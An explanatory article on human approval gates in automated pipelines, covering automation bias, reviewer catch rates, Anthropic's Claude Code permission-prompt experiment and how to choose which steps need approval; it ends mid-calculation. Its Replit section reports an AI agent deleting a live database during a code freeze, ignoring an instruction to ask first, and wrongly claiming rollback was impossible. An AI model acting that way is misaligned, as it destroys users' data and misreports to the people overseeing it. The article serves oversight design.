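# Human approval gates in automated decision pipelines

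## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where the next action waits until a person, called the reviewer, approves or refuses it. The process is called a pipeline, a sequence of automated steps in which each step's output feeds the next, ending in an action with effects outside the system, such as a bank transfer or a letter that stops someone's benefits. Approval gates are common in finance, medicine and public administration, and they have spread to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list silent file deletion, data leaks and unauthorised financial transactions among the things agents may do, and note that agents already ask their users for approval as they work.

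### One payment, four steps

A company might use software to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €8,400 arrives by email. The software's first step extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The second finds the matching purchase order and compares the amounts. The third prepares the transfer, and the fourth sends it to the bank.

A gate can be placed between any two of these steps. Right after the reading step, the reviewer can compare the extracted figures with the invoice and catch a misread digit, but can't catch anything that goes wrong later. After the matching step, the reviewer can check whether the company ordered the goods. Just before the transfer is sent, the reviewer can see all of it, including any earlier errors. Those errors may be harder to notice by then, because the software has turned a messy document into one tidy line with numbers that agree.

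Suppose a fraudster copies a genuine invoice and changes the bank account number. The software reads the false number correctly, finds a real order, confirms that the amounts agree and prepares the transfer. Nothing on the approval screen looks wrong. The reviewer can catch the fraud only by comparing the account with the one the company paid last time, which requires information from outside the pipeline.

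Approval releases the transfer, and it should release only the version the reviewer saw. If the amount or the account changes afterwards, the transfer is a new proposed action and needs a new decision. Refusal stops the transfer, but the supplier still wants the money, so the invoice has to go to someone else, perhaps the purchasing department or whoever investigates fraud. A reviewer who edits the transfer, for example by correcting the account number, has written part of it, so the corrected version is unchecked until the matching step runs again or a second person looks at it.

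Sometimes a reviewer doesn't answer a request to approve a transfer, because they are at lunch or have two hundred other requests. A setting chosen in advance then determines what happens. If the transfer keeps waiting, it is delayed but still needs approval. If it goes out after two hours without an answer, the reviewer has only a veto, because not answering has the same effect as approving.

### The gate on the scale of automation

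*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, distinguishes ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer autonomy. An approval gate is level five on this well-known scale. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, describes level five as the computer "chooses an action and performs it if human approves". At level four the computer only proposes an option, so a clerk would still have to enter the transfer at the bank. At level six the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

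*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted this line of research to attacks. At the third of its five levels, a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, the program selects the target and the human has a limited time to veto. The operator could see the same screen at both levels, but if they are distracted and don't respond, the attack goes ahead only at the fourth.

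A single number for the level of automation doesn't show how much control people have. Shneiderman (2020) argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that designers should seek a high level of both. The payment pipeline has both, since software does all the reading, matching and preparing, and a person still decides whether money leaves the company. But a pipeline can nominally be at level five and have almost no human control because its reviewer approves everything.

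### Before, during and after the action

People also supervise automated systems without making them wait for approval. In monitoring, or "human on the loop", a person watches the pipeline run and can stop it. In review or appeal, a person reconsiders an action that has already taken effect, as in EU content moderation. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), software may make the initial decision about a post, and under the Digital Services Act "appropriately qualified staff" become involved only afterwards.

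The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the distinction between these arrangements. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* defines it as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome, but also applies it to the European right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision, which the article treats as review after the fact. The term "approval gate" is narrower because it covers only arrangements in which a person answers before the action is taken.

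Monitoring prevents harm only if the watcher notices the problem and stops the action in time. The University of York sets the same condition for an automated off switch, which must reliably detect undesirable behaviour and act fast enough to prevent harm. People struggle to meet this condition. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, gives the response time to a malfunction as about one second when the user is watching only a critical function, and several seconds when the user is attending to another task. It also advises against pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time, because monitoring has deteriorated that quickly in laboratory studies. A clerk monitoring outgoing transfers who notices that thirty have gone to the same unknown account can halt only the rest.

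Whether that matters depends on whether the action can be reversed. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be about as bad as the harm itself. If the software overpays a regular supplier by €300, the company can correct the error on the next invoice, so a review at the end of the month is probably enough. If it pays a fraudster who empties the account within the hour, the company can use a later review to find the cause, compensate whoever lost money and change the rule, but it cannot recover the payment. Publishing private data and erasing the only copy of a file are also irreversible. For these actions, approval beforehand is the only one of the three arrangements that guarantees a person the chance to prevent the first harmful case, though monitoring may limit how many follow.

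An automated check is a rule or model that allows or blocks a proposed action without a human judging the particular case. It can also stop an irreversible action in time. Many pipelines combine automated checks with human review, so that the check settles most actions and passes the rest to a reviewer. The escalation rate is the share of proposed actions passed to a reviewer. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, supports varying the level of oversight in general terms: processing that puts people's rights at high risk needs more formal and fail-safe oversight, while lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach.

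### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Holding an action gives the reviewer time to judge it, but usually with the system's own output on the screen. This can lead to automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Following wrong output is an error of commission. For example, a clerk approves a transfer because the screen shows "matched", although the supplier's file, one click away, has a different account number. Missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission. For example, the clerk does not check a suspicious transfer because the software, which normally flags such transfers, shows no warning.

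In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flying task. Eighty students steered a symbol with a joystick while responding to 100 events shown on gauges and as points on a map. One group had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other had only the instruments. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were.

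The aid gave no prompt on six events. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, while the students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The aided students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94. They still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group. The aid helped with ordinary events and hurt on the few where it failed. That is a problem for approval gates, because those few are the main reason to have a reviewer. The rates do not carry over to a gate, because the students had to respond live while doing a second task, whereas an action at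 a gate waits for the reviewer.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, also reports both kinds of error among people using imperfect decision aids. It describes a related lapse, complacency, in which people check automation too little while other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices showed complacency, and simple practice did not remove it.

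Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve as they accept prompt after prompt to let the agent continue. It differs from automation bias, which comes from what the system shows or fails to show and can affect even the first request of the day. Cutting a clerk's load from five transfers a day to three would do little if the clerk always trusts the word "matched". Fatigue, however, could set in even if the screen carried no recommendation. The two problems can occur together, and a tired reviewer is probably more inclined to rely on the screen's recommendation.

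### Base rate, catch rate and false refusal rate

Three numbers describe how a gate performs. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. The last two also apply to an automated check.

Suppose the payment pipeline proposes 1,000 transfers and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 percent. Suppose also that the reviewer has a catch rate of 80 percent and a false refusal rate of 10 percent. These figures are invented for the arithmetic.

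| Proposed transfers | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops eight of the ten harmful transfers, but those eight make up only about 7 percent of the 107 refusals. The other 99 refusals delay payments to honest suppliers. If 10 percent of the same number of transfers were harmful, a reviewer with the same skill would make 80 correct refusals and 90 false ones, so nearly half of all refusals would be right.

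The FAA standard likewise notes that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system will produce many false alarms, and users then tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off the alarms. An automated check that flags transfers for a reviewer has the same problem.

The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a gate. The reviewer above is right 899 times out of 1,000, while one who approves everything without reading is right 990 times but catches no errors.

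A catch rate is hard to estimate from ordinary traffic. At 20 requests a day and a base rate of 1 percent, a harmful transfer appears about once in five working days, and the organisation may never discover the ones the reviewer wrongly approves. It can instead estimate the rate with seeded test cases, which are known harmful requests that it makes safe to approve and places among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has worsened.

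### What a gate is for

A catch rate measures how well a gate prevents harm, but organisations also put people at gates for other reasons. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles for the human in an automated decision. In corrective roles, the person fixes errors, fits a general rule to an unusual situation or counters bias. In a resilience role, the person is a backstop when the system fails. Justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles concern the reasons for a decision, the dignity of the person it affects and who answers for it.

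Most approval gates exist to prevent harm, to give an affected person a human decision, to make someone responsible, or to satisfy a law. A gate can serve any of these purposes without serving the others.

A human decision, someone to blame, and fewer mistakes are separate things, and an approval gate doesn't necessarily provide all three. In a benefits office, for example, software might propose stopping a family's housing benefit, with a caseworker required to approve. One caseworker might read the whole file, phone the family, and still stop the payment because nobody notices that the income record is wrong. The family has had a human decision but is harmed anyway. Another caseworker might approve forty such proposals in an hour. The office then knows whom to blame for each one, but no family has had a real human decision. If the office replaced both caseworkers with an automated check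 that was better than either at finding wrong income records, fewer families would lose money by mistake, even though no human would be making the decisions.

The legal purpose is the easiest to meet on paper. European law requires human oversight or intervention for some automated systems. DLA Piper, a law firm, observes that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person limited time. It is doubtful that such a reviewer can fairly be held responsible, and Verfassungsblog raises the question of whether mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

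The payment pipeline is simpler than the benefits office in this respect, because a supplier does not mind whether a human approved the transfer as long as the money arrives. The company wants to avoid paying fraudsters and to know who approved each payment. If a reviewer signs everything without reading it, the company has a complete record of approvals but no protection against false invoices.

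## How often reviewers catch a harmful action

Even reviewers who read what they approve miss many harmful actions. In experiments, people have caught more than 90 percent of harmful items under good conditions and about 14 percent under bad ones. Catch rates fall when harm is rare and when the system's output is misleading, and there is some evidence that they also fall as a session goes on.

### When the system's output is wrong

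In a 1999 journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described a simulated flying task in which some students had a computer aid. These students caught about 59 percent of the problems when the aid was silent, but only 35 percent when it gave wrong advice, based on error rates in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

The lower figure is probably more relevant to an approval gate. When a clerk opens a prepared transfer, the software has already chosen the supplier, the amount and the account, so the clerk is looking at a recommendation. That can sway the clerk even if the word "approve" isn't on the screen.

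Skitka also asked the students how they saw the aid. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, or that it made their answers more accurate, made more errors of both kinds. Among 39 students, each belief had a correlation of around 0.6 with following false recommendations. Aviation Today connects this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone, with the computer counting as a group member.

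Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance" because, they argue, the word misdescribes the causes and leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which address only some of those causes. The objection has some merit in the payment clerk's case. If a check that usually finds fraud raises no warning, the transfer is less likely to be fraudulent, and the clerk can reasonably examine it a little less closely. The error is relaxing too much, which is difficult to judge from a single case.

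Professional pilots did much the same as students in a laboratory, who have little training and nothing at stake. In a study described by Aviation Today, pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm a real engine fire. When the alert system falsely indicated a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Reviewers' reports of how they check are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

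The pilots fit the finding of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that expertise does not protect against complacency or bias. Experts have no more attention to divide than novices, and may have more reason to trust the system because they have seen it work many times. The review also concludes that instruction does not prevent automation bias.

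A second experiment by Skitka partly qualifies that conclusion. In it, 144 students did the flying task, some alone and some in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's recommendations and another that they must. She taught a third group about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Out of six false recommendations, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Explaining the errors helped, but the third group still followed about 43 percent of the false recommendations. The explanation made no difference to how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce.

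Neither adding a second person nor printing "Verify" beside each recommendation reduced either kind of error. This is discouraging for organisations that require two signatures on a payment. But the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment did not test a second person whose only job was to check.

### When harm is rare

Research on visual search suggests that a reviewer's catch rate depends on how common harmful actions are. A clerk who finds 80 percent of fraudulent transfers when one in ten is fraudulent may not find 80 percent when only one in a thousand is.

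In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, although the targets were no harder to see.

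The usual explanation is that after many images with nothing in them, observers inspect less of each one before answering "not there", so they answer faster and are wrong more often. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. A payment clerk could similarly keep checking the amount and the supplier's name on every transfer but gradually stop opening the supplier's file.

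Some researchers suspected a simpler cause, that observers had noticed the target but answered "not there" out of habit before they could stop themselves. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in some experiments but not in later ones that used realistic X-ray images of luggage, so hasty answers cannot fully explain the effect.

Searchers miss much rarer targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game where players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Mitroff thinks searchers adjust to how often each target appears and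 neglect the ones they almost never see.

A reviewer's average catch rate can hide a failure to catch rarer kinds of harm. Suppose 1 percent of a company's proposed payments are harmful, mostly duplicates and misread amounts, and a genuine invoice with a changed bank account turns up once in 5,000 payments. The clerk who reviews the payments could become good at finding duplicates and still miss nearly every changed account.

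*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and describes the effect as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates that range up to 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one of several things that make an X-ray image difficult. Base rates in cancer screening are very low. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

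The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that the task was fairly easy, since participants made few errors of any kind. If so, making the harmful feature obvious may matter more at an approval gate than finding unusually vigilant reviewers.

These experiments resemble an approval gate more closely than the flying task does, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. Even with unlimited time, people cut their search short. The main difference is that a reviewer usually has to understand a request as well as see it, and visual search experiments do not measure how rarity affects understanding.

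### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

When harmful actions are rare, reviewers also get little practice at catching them over months and years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, and it deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the system and step in when it fails. As the system becomes more reliable, the operator steps in less often and is less prepared to do so.

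Reviewers miss harmful actions partly because they lack skill. Operators learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the effects of their actions, and they remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would never gain the same knowledge. In an accounts office, a clerk who matched invoices by hand for ten years may know that a certain supplier never bills in round numbers. A successor who has only seen invoices already marked "matched" may not know this.

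An operator who has watched a system run acceptably for a long time also has little motivation to keep looking. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory comment box on an approval screen would probably fail for the same reason.

She also thought the task itself could be impossible. A company installs an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the computer's reasoning at the speed it works, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision in the first place, it isn't clear why anyone should prefer it when the person and the computer disagree.

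That argument is weaker at an approval gate than in a control room. The transfer waits for approval, so the clerk doesn't have to keep pace with the software. The clerk may also know things the software doesn't, or can learn them by calling the supplier. A reviewer with separate information can catch some of the system's errors even if the reviewer is worse than the system overall. The argument mostly still holds where the reviewer has only the information the system had.

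Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and experience in industrial plants, and did not run her own experiment. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also tended to rely too much on AI when working slightly outside their own field, for example when programming in a language new to them.

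### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic, an AI company, has directly measured the catch rate at an approval gate. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had arranged otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these decisions and published an experiment supporting the change.

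Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people reviewing permission prompts catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

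The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent). The automated check, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
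|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester for every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A reviewer who received only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not include that arrangement.

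Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. The check's rate stayed about the same, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each dangerous command appeared. Testers who approved everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, which alone would lower the later figure.

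With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points in either direction. It is less certain that the figure would hold elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not touch their own code, and people may take more care with files they would have to recover themselves. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Presumably, even more testers would have missed a subtler command that fitted the task but did slightly more than it should.

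The experiment also covered only shell commands in programming sessions, so it provides little evidence about a nurse approving a dose or a clerk approving a payment. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that scored higher. Its announcement does not report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

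No independent replication of Anthropic's result seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The nearest support comes from a study by Yan, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions in one of three ways: approving each action, leaving the review to a model, or writing policies in advance. Most of the agent's overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. This agrees with the direction of Anthropic's result but doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

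The catch rate was much higher in an informal online game. Players caught about two thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The game's author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous. One involved a settings file where some developers keep passwords for online services, so the danger depended on whether the file contained any, which the player could not see.

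The gap between 14 percent and two thirds probably has a lot to do with what people thought their task was. The players were there to spot threats, and the observers in Wolfe's laboratory knew they were searching for a tool. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. Most users of an AI agent are in the testers' position. A payment clerk who only approves transfers is somewhere in between, because the job is to check transfers but almost all of them are in order.

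### What a 97 percent approval rate proves

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate does not establish that many users approve prompts unread.

Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the other 999, an approval rate of 99.9 percent. A reviewer who approves 97 percent refuses 30 actions in every 1,000, at least 29 of them harmless. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers, each with 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

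| Reviewer | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Careful but fussy | 10 | 290 | 97% | 100% |
| Fussy about the wrong things | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two reviewers in the middle have the same approval rate, but one catches every harmful action and the other catches none. An approval rate proves that harm is getting through only if the reviewer refuses fewer actions than are harmful. The catch rate is at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate, which is the share of actions that are harmful. If 5 percent of Claude Code's prompts were for harmful actions, users who refused 3 percent of prompts could catch at most 60 percent of them. If fewer than 3 percent were, the approval rate would put no limit on the catch rate. Anthropic does not give the base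 rate.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with about 3 percent of individual commands, so they don't approve everything they are shown. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, since plans are written in ordinary language and users know what they wanted. But users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another design. They could read plans and commands with equal care and still reject more plans because they disliked more of them.

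Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of impatience. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched permission prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Those users had removed the approval gate, though some may have been working on an isolated machine where little could go wrong.

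Developers describe being more selective about what they approve. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They also acknowledged that trust and time pressure affected how closely they looked. Like the pilots' answers about engine fires, these are self-reports, which are a better guide to how carefully people intend to review actions than to what they do after dozens of prompts.

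### When people trust the system too little

People can also err by rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. Their participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, and money depended on the result. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

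Industrial operators behaved similarly long before the tendency had a name. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

Reviewers at an approval gate who distrust automation would err mainly by refusing correct actions. A clerk who distrusts invoice-matching software might send back correct invoices or repeat every match by hand, and suppliers would wait longer for their money. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether review is good or bad.

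Algorithm aversion and automation bias seem to arise under different conditions. Aversion is most likely when people have seen the system fail and have their own opinion to use instead. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people generally gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from another person. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, and among experienced forecasters. Automation bias is more likely when the system is usually right, checking takes effort, and reviewers seldom learn of their mistakes. Many approval gates meet all three conditions, the last because an organisation may never discover the harmful actions its reviewers approved.

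Distrust does not reliably protect against automation bias. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid was less accurate than it was, but followed most of its false recommendations. A reviewer can distrust a system and still approve its actions when busy. After a well-publicised fraud, the same reviewer might refuse legitimate payments for several weeks.

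## Choosing which steps need human approval

Reviewers are more likely to miss harm when it is rare, so a gate on a harmless step takes up their time and makes them more likely to miss harm at other steps. An organisation needs a way to identify the few steps where human approval is worth the delay.

### The procedure

The organisation first lists every step that changes something outside the pipeline. In the payment example, the list includes sending the transfer, as well as steps that people tend to forget, such as emailing the supplier a confirmation or deleting old invoices. It leaves out reading an invoice and matching it to a purchase order, because errors there do no harm until a later step acts on them.

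It then rates each step on four points: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it does if it is wrong, who bears that harm, and whether the person in charge asked for it. Who bears the harm matters because a company can reasonably risk €300 of its own money to save time, but has less right to take the same risk with a tenant's housing benefit.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, if an agent has permission to delete files and a user tells it to tidy one folder, it might also delete last year's accounts, even though the user didn't want that.

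Finally, the organisation decides for each step whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a fixed order for applying the rules that govern this choice. Rules that block actions come first and override everything else, rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides whatever remains. A payment under €500 to an account on a fraud list is therefore blocked even if another rule allows payments that small, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person.

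The payment company's list might look like this:

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Who bears it | Did anyone ask for it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft transfer | Yes, by deleting it | None | Nobody | Yes | Allow |
| Pay a regular supplier €300 | Yes, on the next invoice | Small | Company | Yes | Allow |
| Pay €8,400 to a newly changed account | Not after someone withdraws the money | €8,400 | Company and unpaid supplier | The payment, but not the new account | Ask a person |
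| Delete the invoice archive | Only from a backup | Large | Company | No | Block |

Huang and Zhou warn that the categories are hard to draw. Categories that are too coarse make the system block safe actions, and ones that are too fine are a burden to keep up to date. For example, "send an email" is too coarse if it covers both a note to a colleague and a message to 40,000 customers.

### Whether an action can be undone

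The same command can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. Deleting a file loses at most a day's changes if the file is in last night's backup, but without a backup the whole file is lost. A company may be able to recall a bank transfer shortly after sending it, but after that, getting the money back depends on the recipient's goodwill. A rule based on the name of the action, such as "deletions need approval", will therefore require approval too often in some places and too rarely in others.

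To reverse a mistake, someone also has to notice it in time. If a company can recall payments for 24 hours but checks its accounts once a month, its payments are irreversible in practice.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The reminder would take seconds to correct, but the user might not notice the mistake until after missing a dose.

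Harm can also outlast the correction. A benefits office can repay housing benefit that it stopped by mistake, but it can't give a family back the flat they lost in the meantime. Similarly, an employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant may have filled the post by the time anyone finds the error.

### The last cheap place to stop

A gate belongs at the last point before a refusal would waste work or come too late. If the reviewer approves earlier, later steps can still introduce errors. For the supplier payment, that point is just before the transfer goes to the bank. For a mailing of 40,000 letters, it is before printing rather than before posting, because a refusal after printing wastes the printed letters.

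Operator's instructions followed much the same rule. As Willison quotes them, the agent was to ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the system, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, and not to ask before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart.

Human approval has to come before an automated system types sensitive information into a web form, because the page can collect text before anyone presses "submit." OpenAI's current guidance for developers treats typing such information into a form as sending it.

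### Removing the need for a gate

Before adding a gate, an organisation should check whether it can make the action reversible or limit the damage. For example, a backup lets it restore data even after a reviewer has mistakenly approved a harmful deletion.

An email system can wait ten minutes before sending each message so that the sender can withdraw it. A shop can show new prices to 1 percent of its customers first and restore the old ones if the orders look strange. A spending limit caps how much money a faulty agent can lose. Narrow permissions rule out some mistakes altogether. For example, an agent that only reads a database shouldn't have a password that lets it delete the contents.

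Delayed sending and staged release help only if a person or an automated check looks for problems during the delay, whereas spending limits and narrow permissions work without monitoring.

Huang and Zhou describe several nested limits on an agent. The innermost is a sandbox, an isolated area where a program can't affect the rest of the computer. Around it are restrictions on file and network access, then limits on the number of requests and the budget. The outer limits matter because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. A €500 limit per payment would still allow a hundred payments of €499, so the company also needs a daily limit. Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do, and Huang and Zhou say the main difficulty is finding the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent finish its task.

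### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI programming agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database, although its user had reportedly told it to change nothing. The user, who was testing the agent, was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

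Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. A report in the AI Incident Database describes screenshots in which the agent admitted ignoring an instruction to always ask. The screenshots add little support for his claim, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate.

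The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a database, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be reversed. The Replit case suggests that this information should come from the backup system and not from the agent.

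Lemkin had asked for an approval gate, but all he had was an instruction to ask for permission, which works only if the agent follows it. A real gate works even if the agent ignores its instructions. For example, a separate program could keep the database password and use it only after a person approves the command.

Even so, a gate might not have been the best remedy. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad announcing an automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". An agent that can reach only a test copy can delete all of it without harming customers, and the user doesn't have to answer any prompts. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback systems and was developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

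### When a gate pays for itself

Some actions remain harmful and irreversible whatever precautions an organisation takes. Whether a gate on them is worthwhile is partly a matter of arithmetic.

For a single proposed action, multiplying the base rate by the catch rate and the loss gives the expected saving. Against this, the review costs something whether or not the action is harmful. The reviewer may also refuse a harmless action, which could mean a late payment, an annoyed supplier and the work of submitting it again. The gate pays for itself when:

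**base rate × catch rate × loss > review cost + (1 − base rate) × false refusal rate × cost of a false refusal**

The loss in this formula is what the organisation saves by stopping the action instead of correcting it later. If a clerk can correct a €300 overpayment in ten minutes, the loss is ten minutes' work.

For illustration, suppose a pipeline proposes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful and would cause a loss of $20,000. Each review costs $1. The reviewer wrongly refuses 3 percent of the harmless actions, and each wrongful refusal costs $30.

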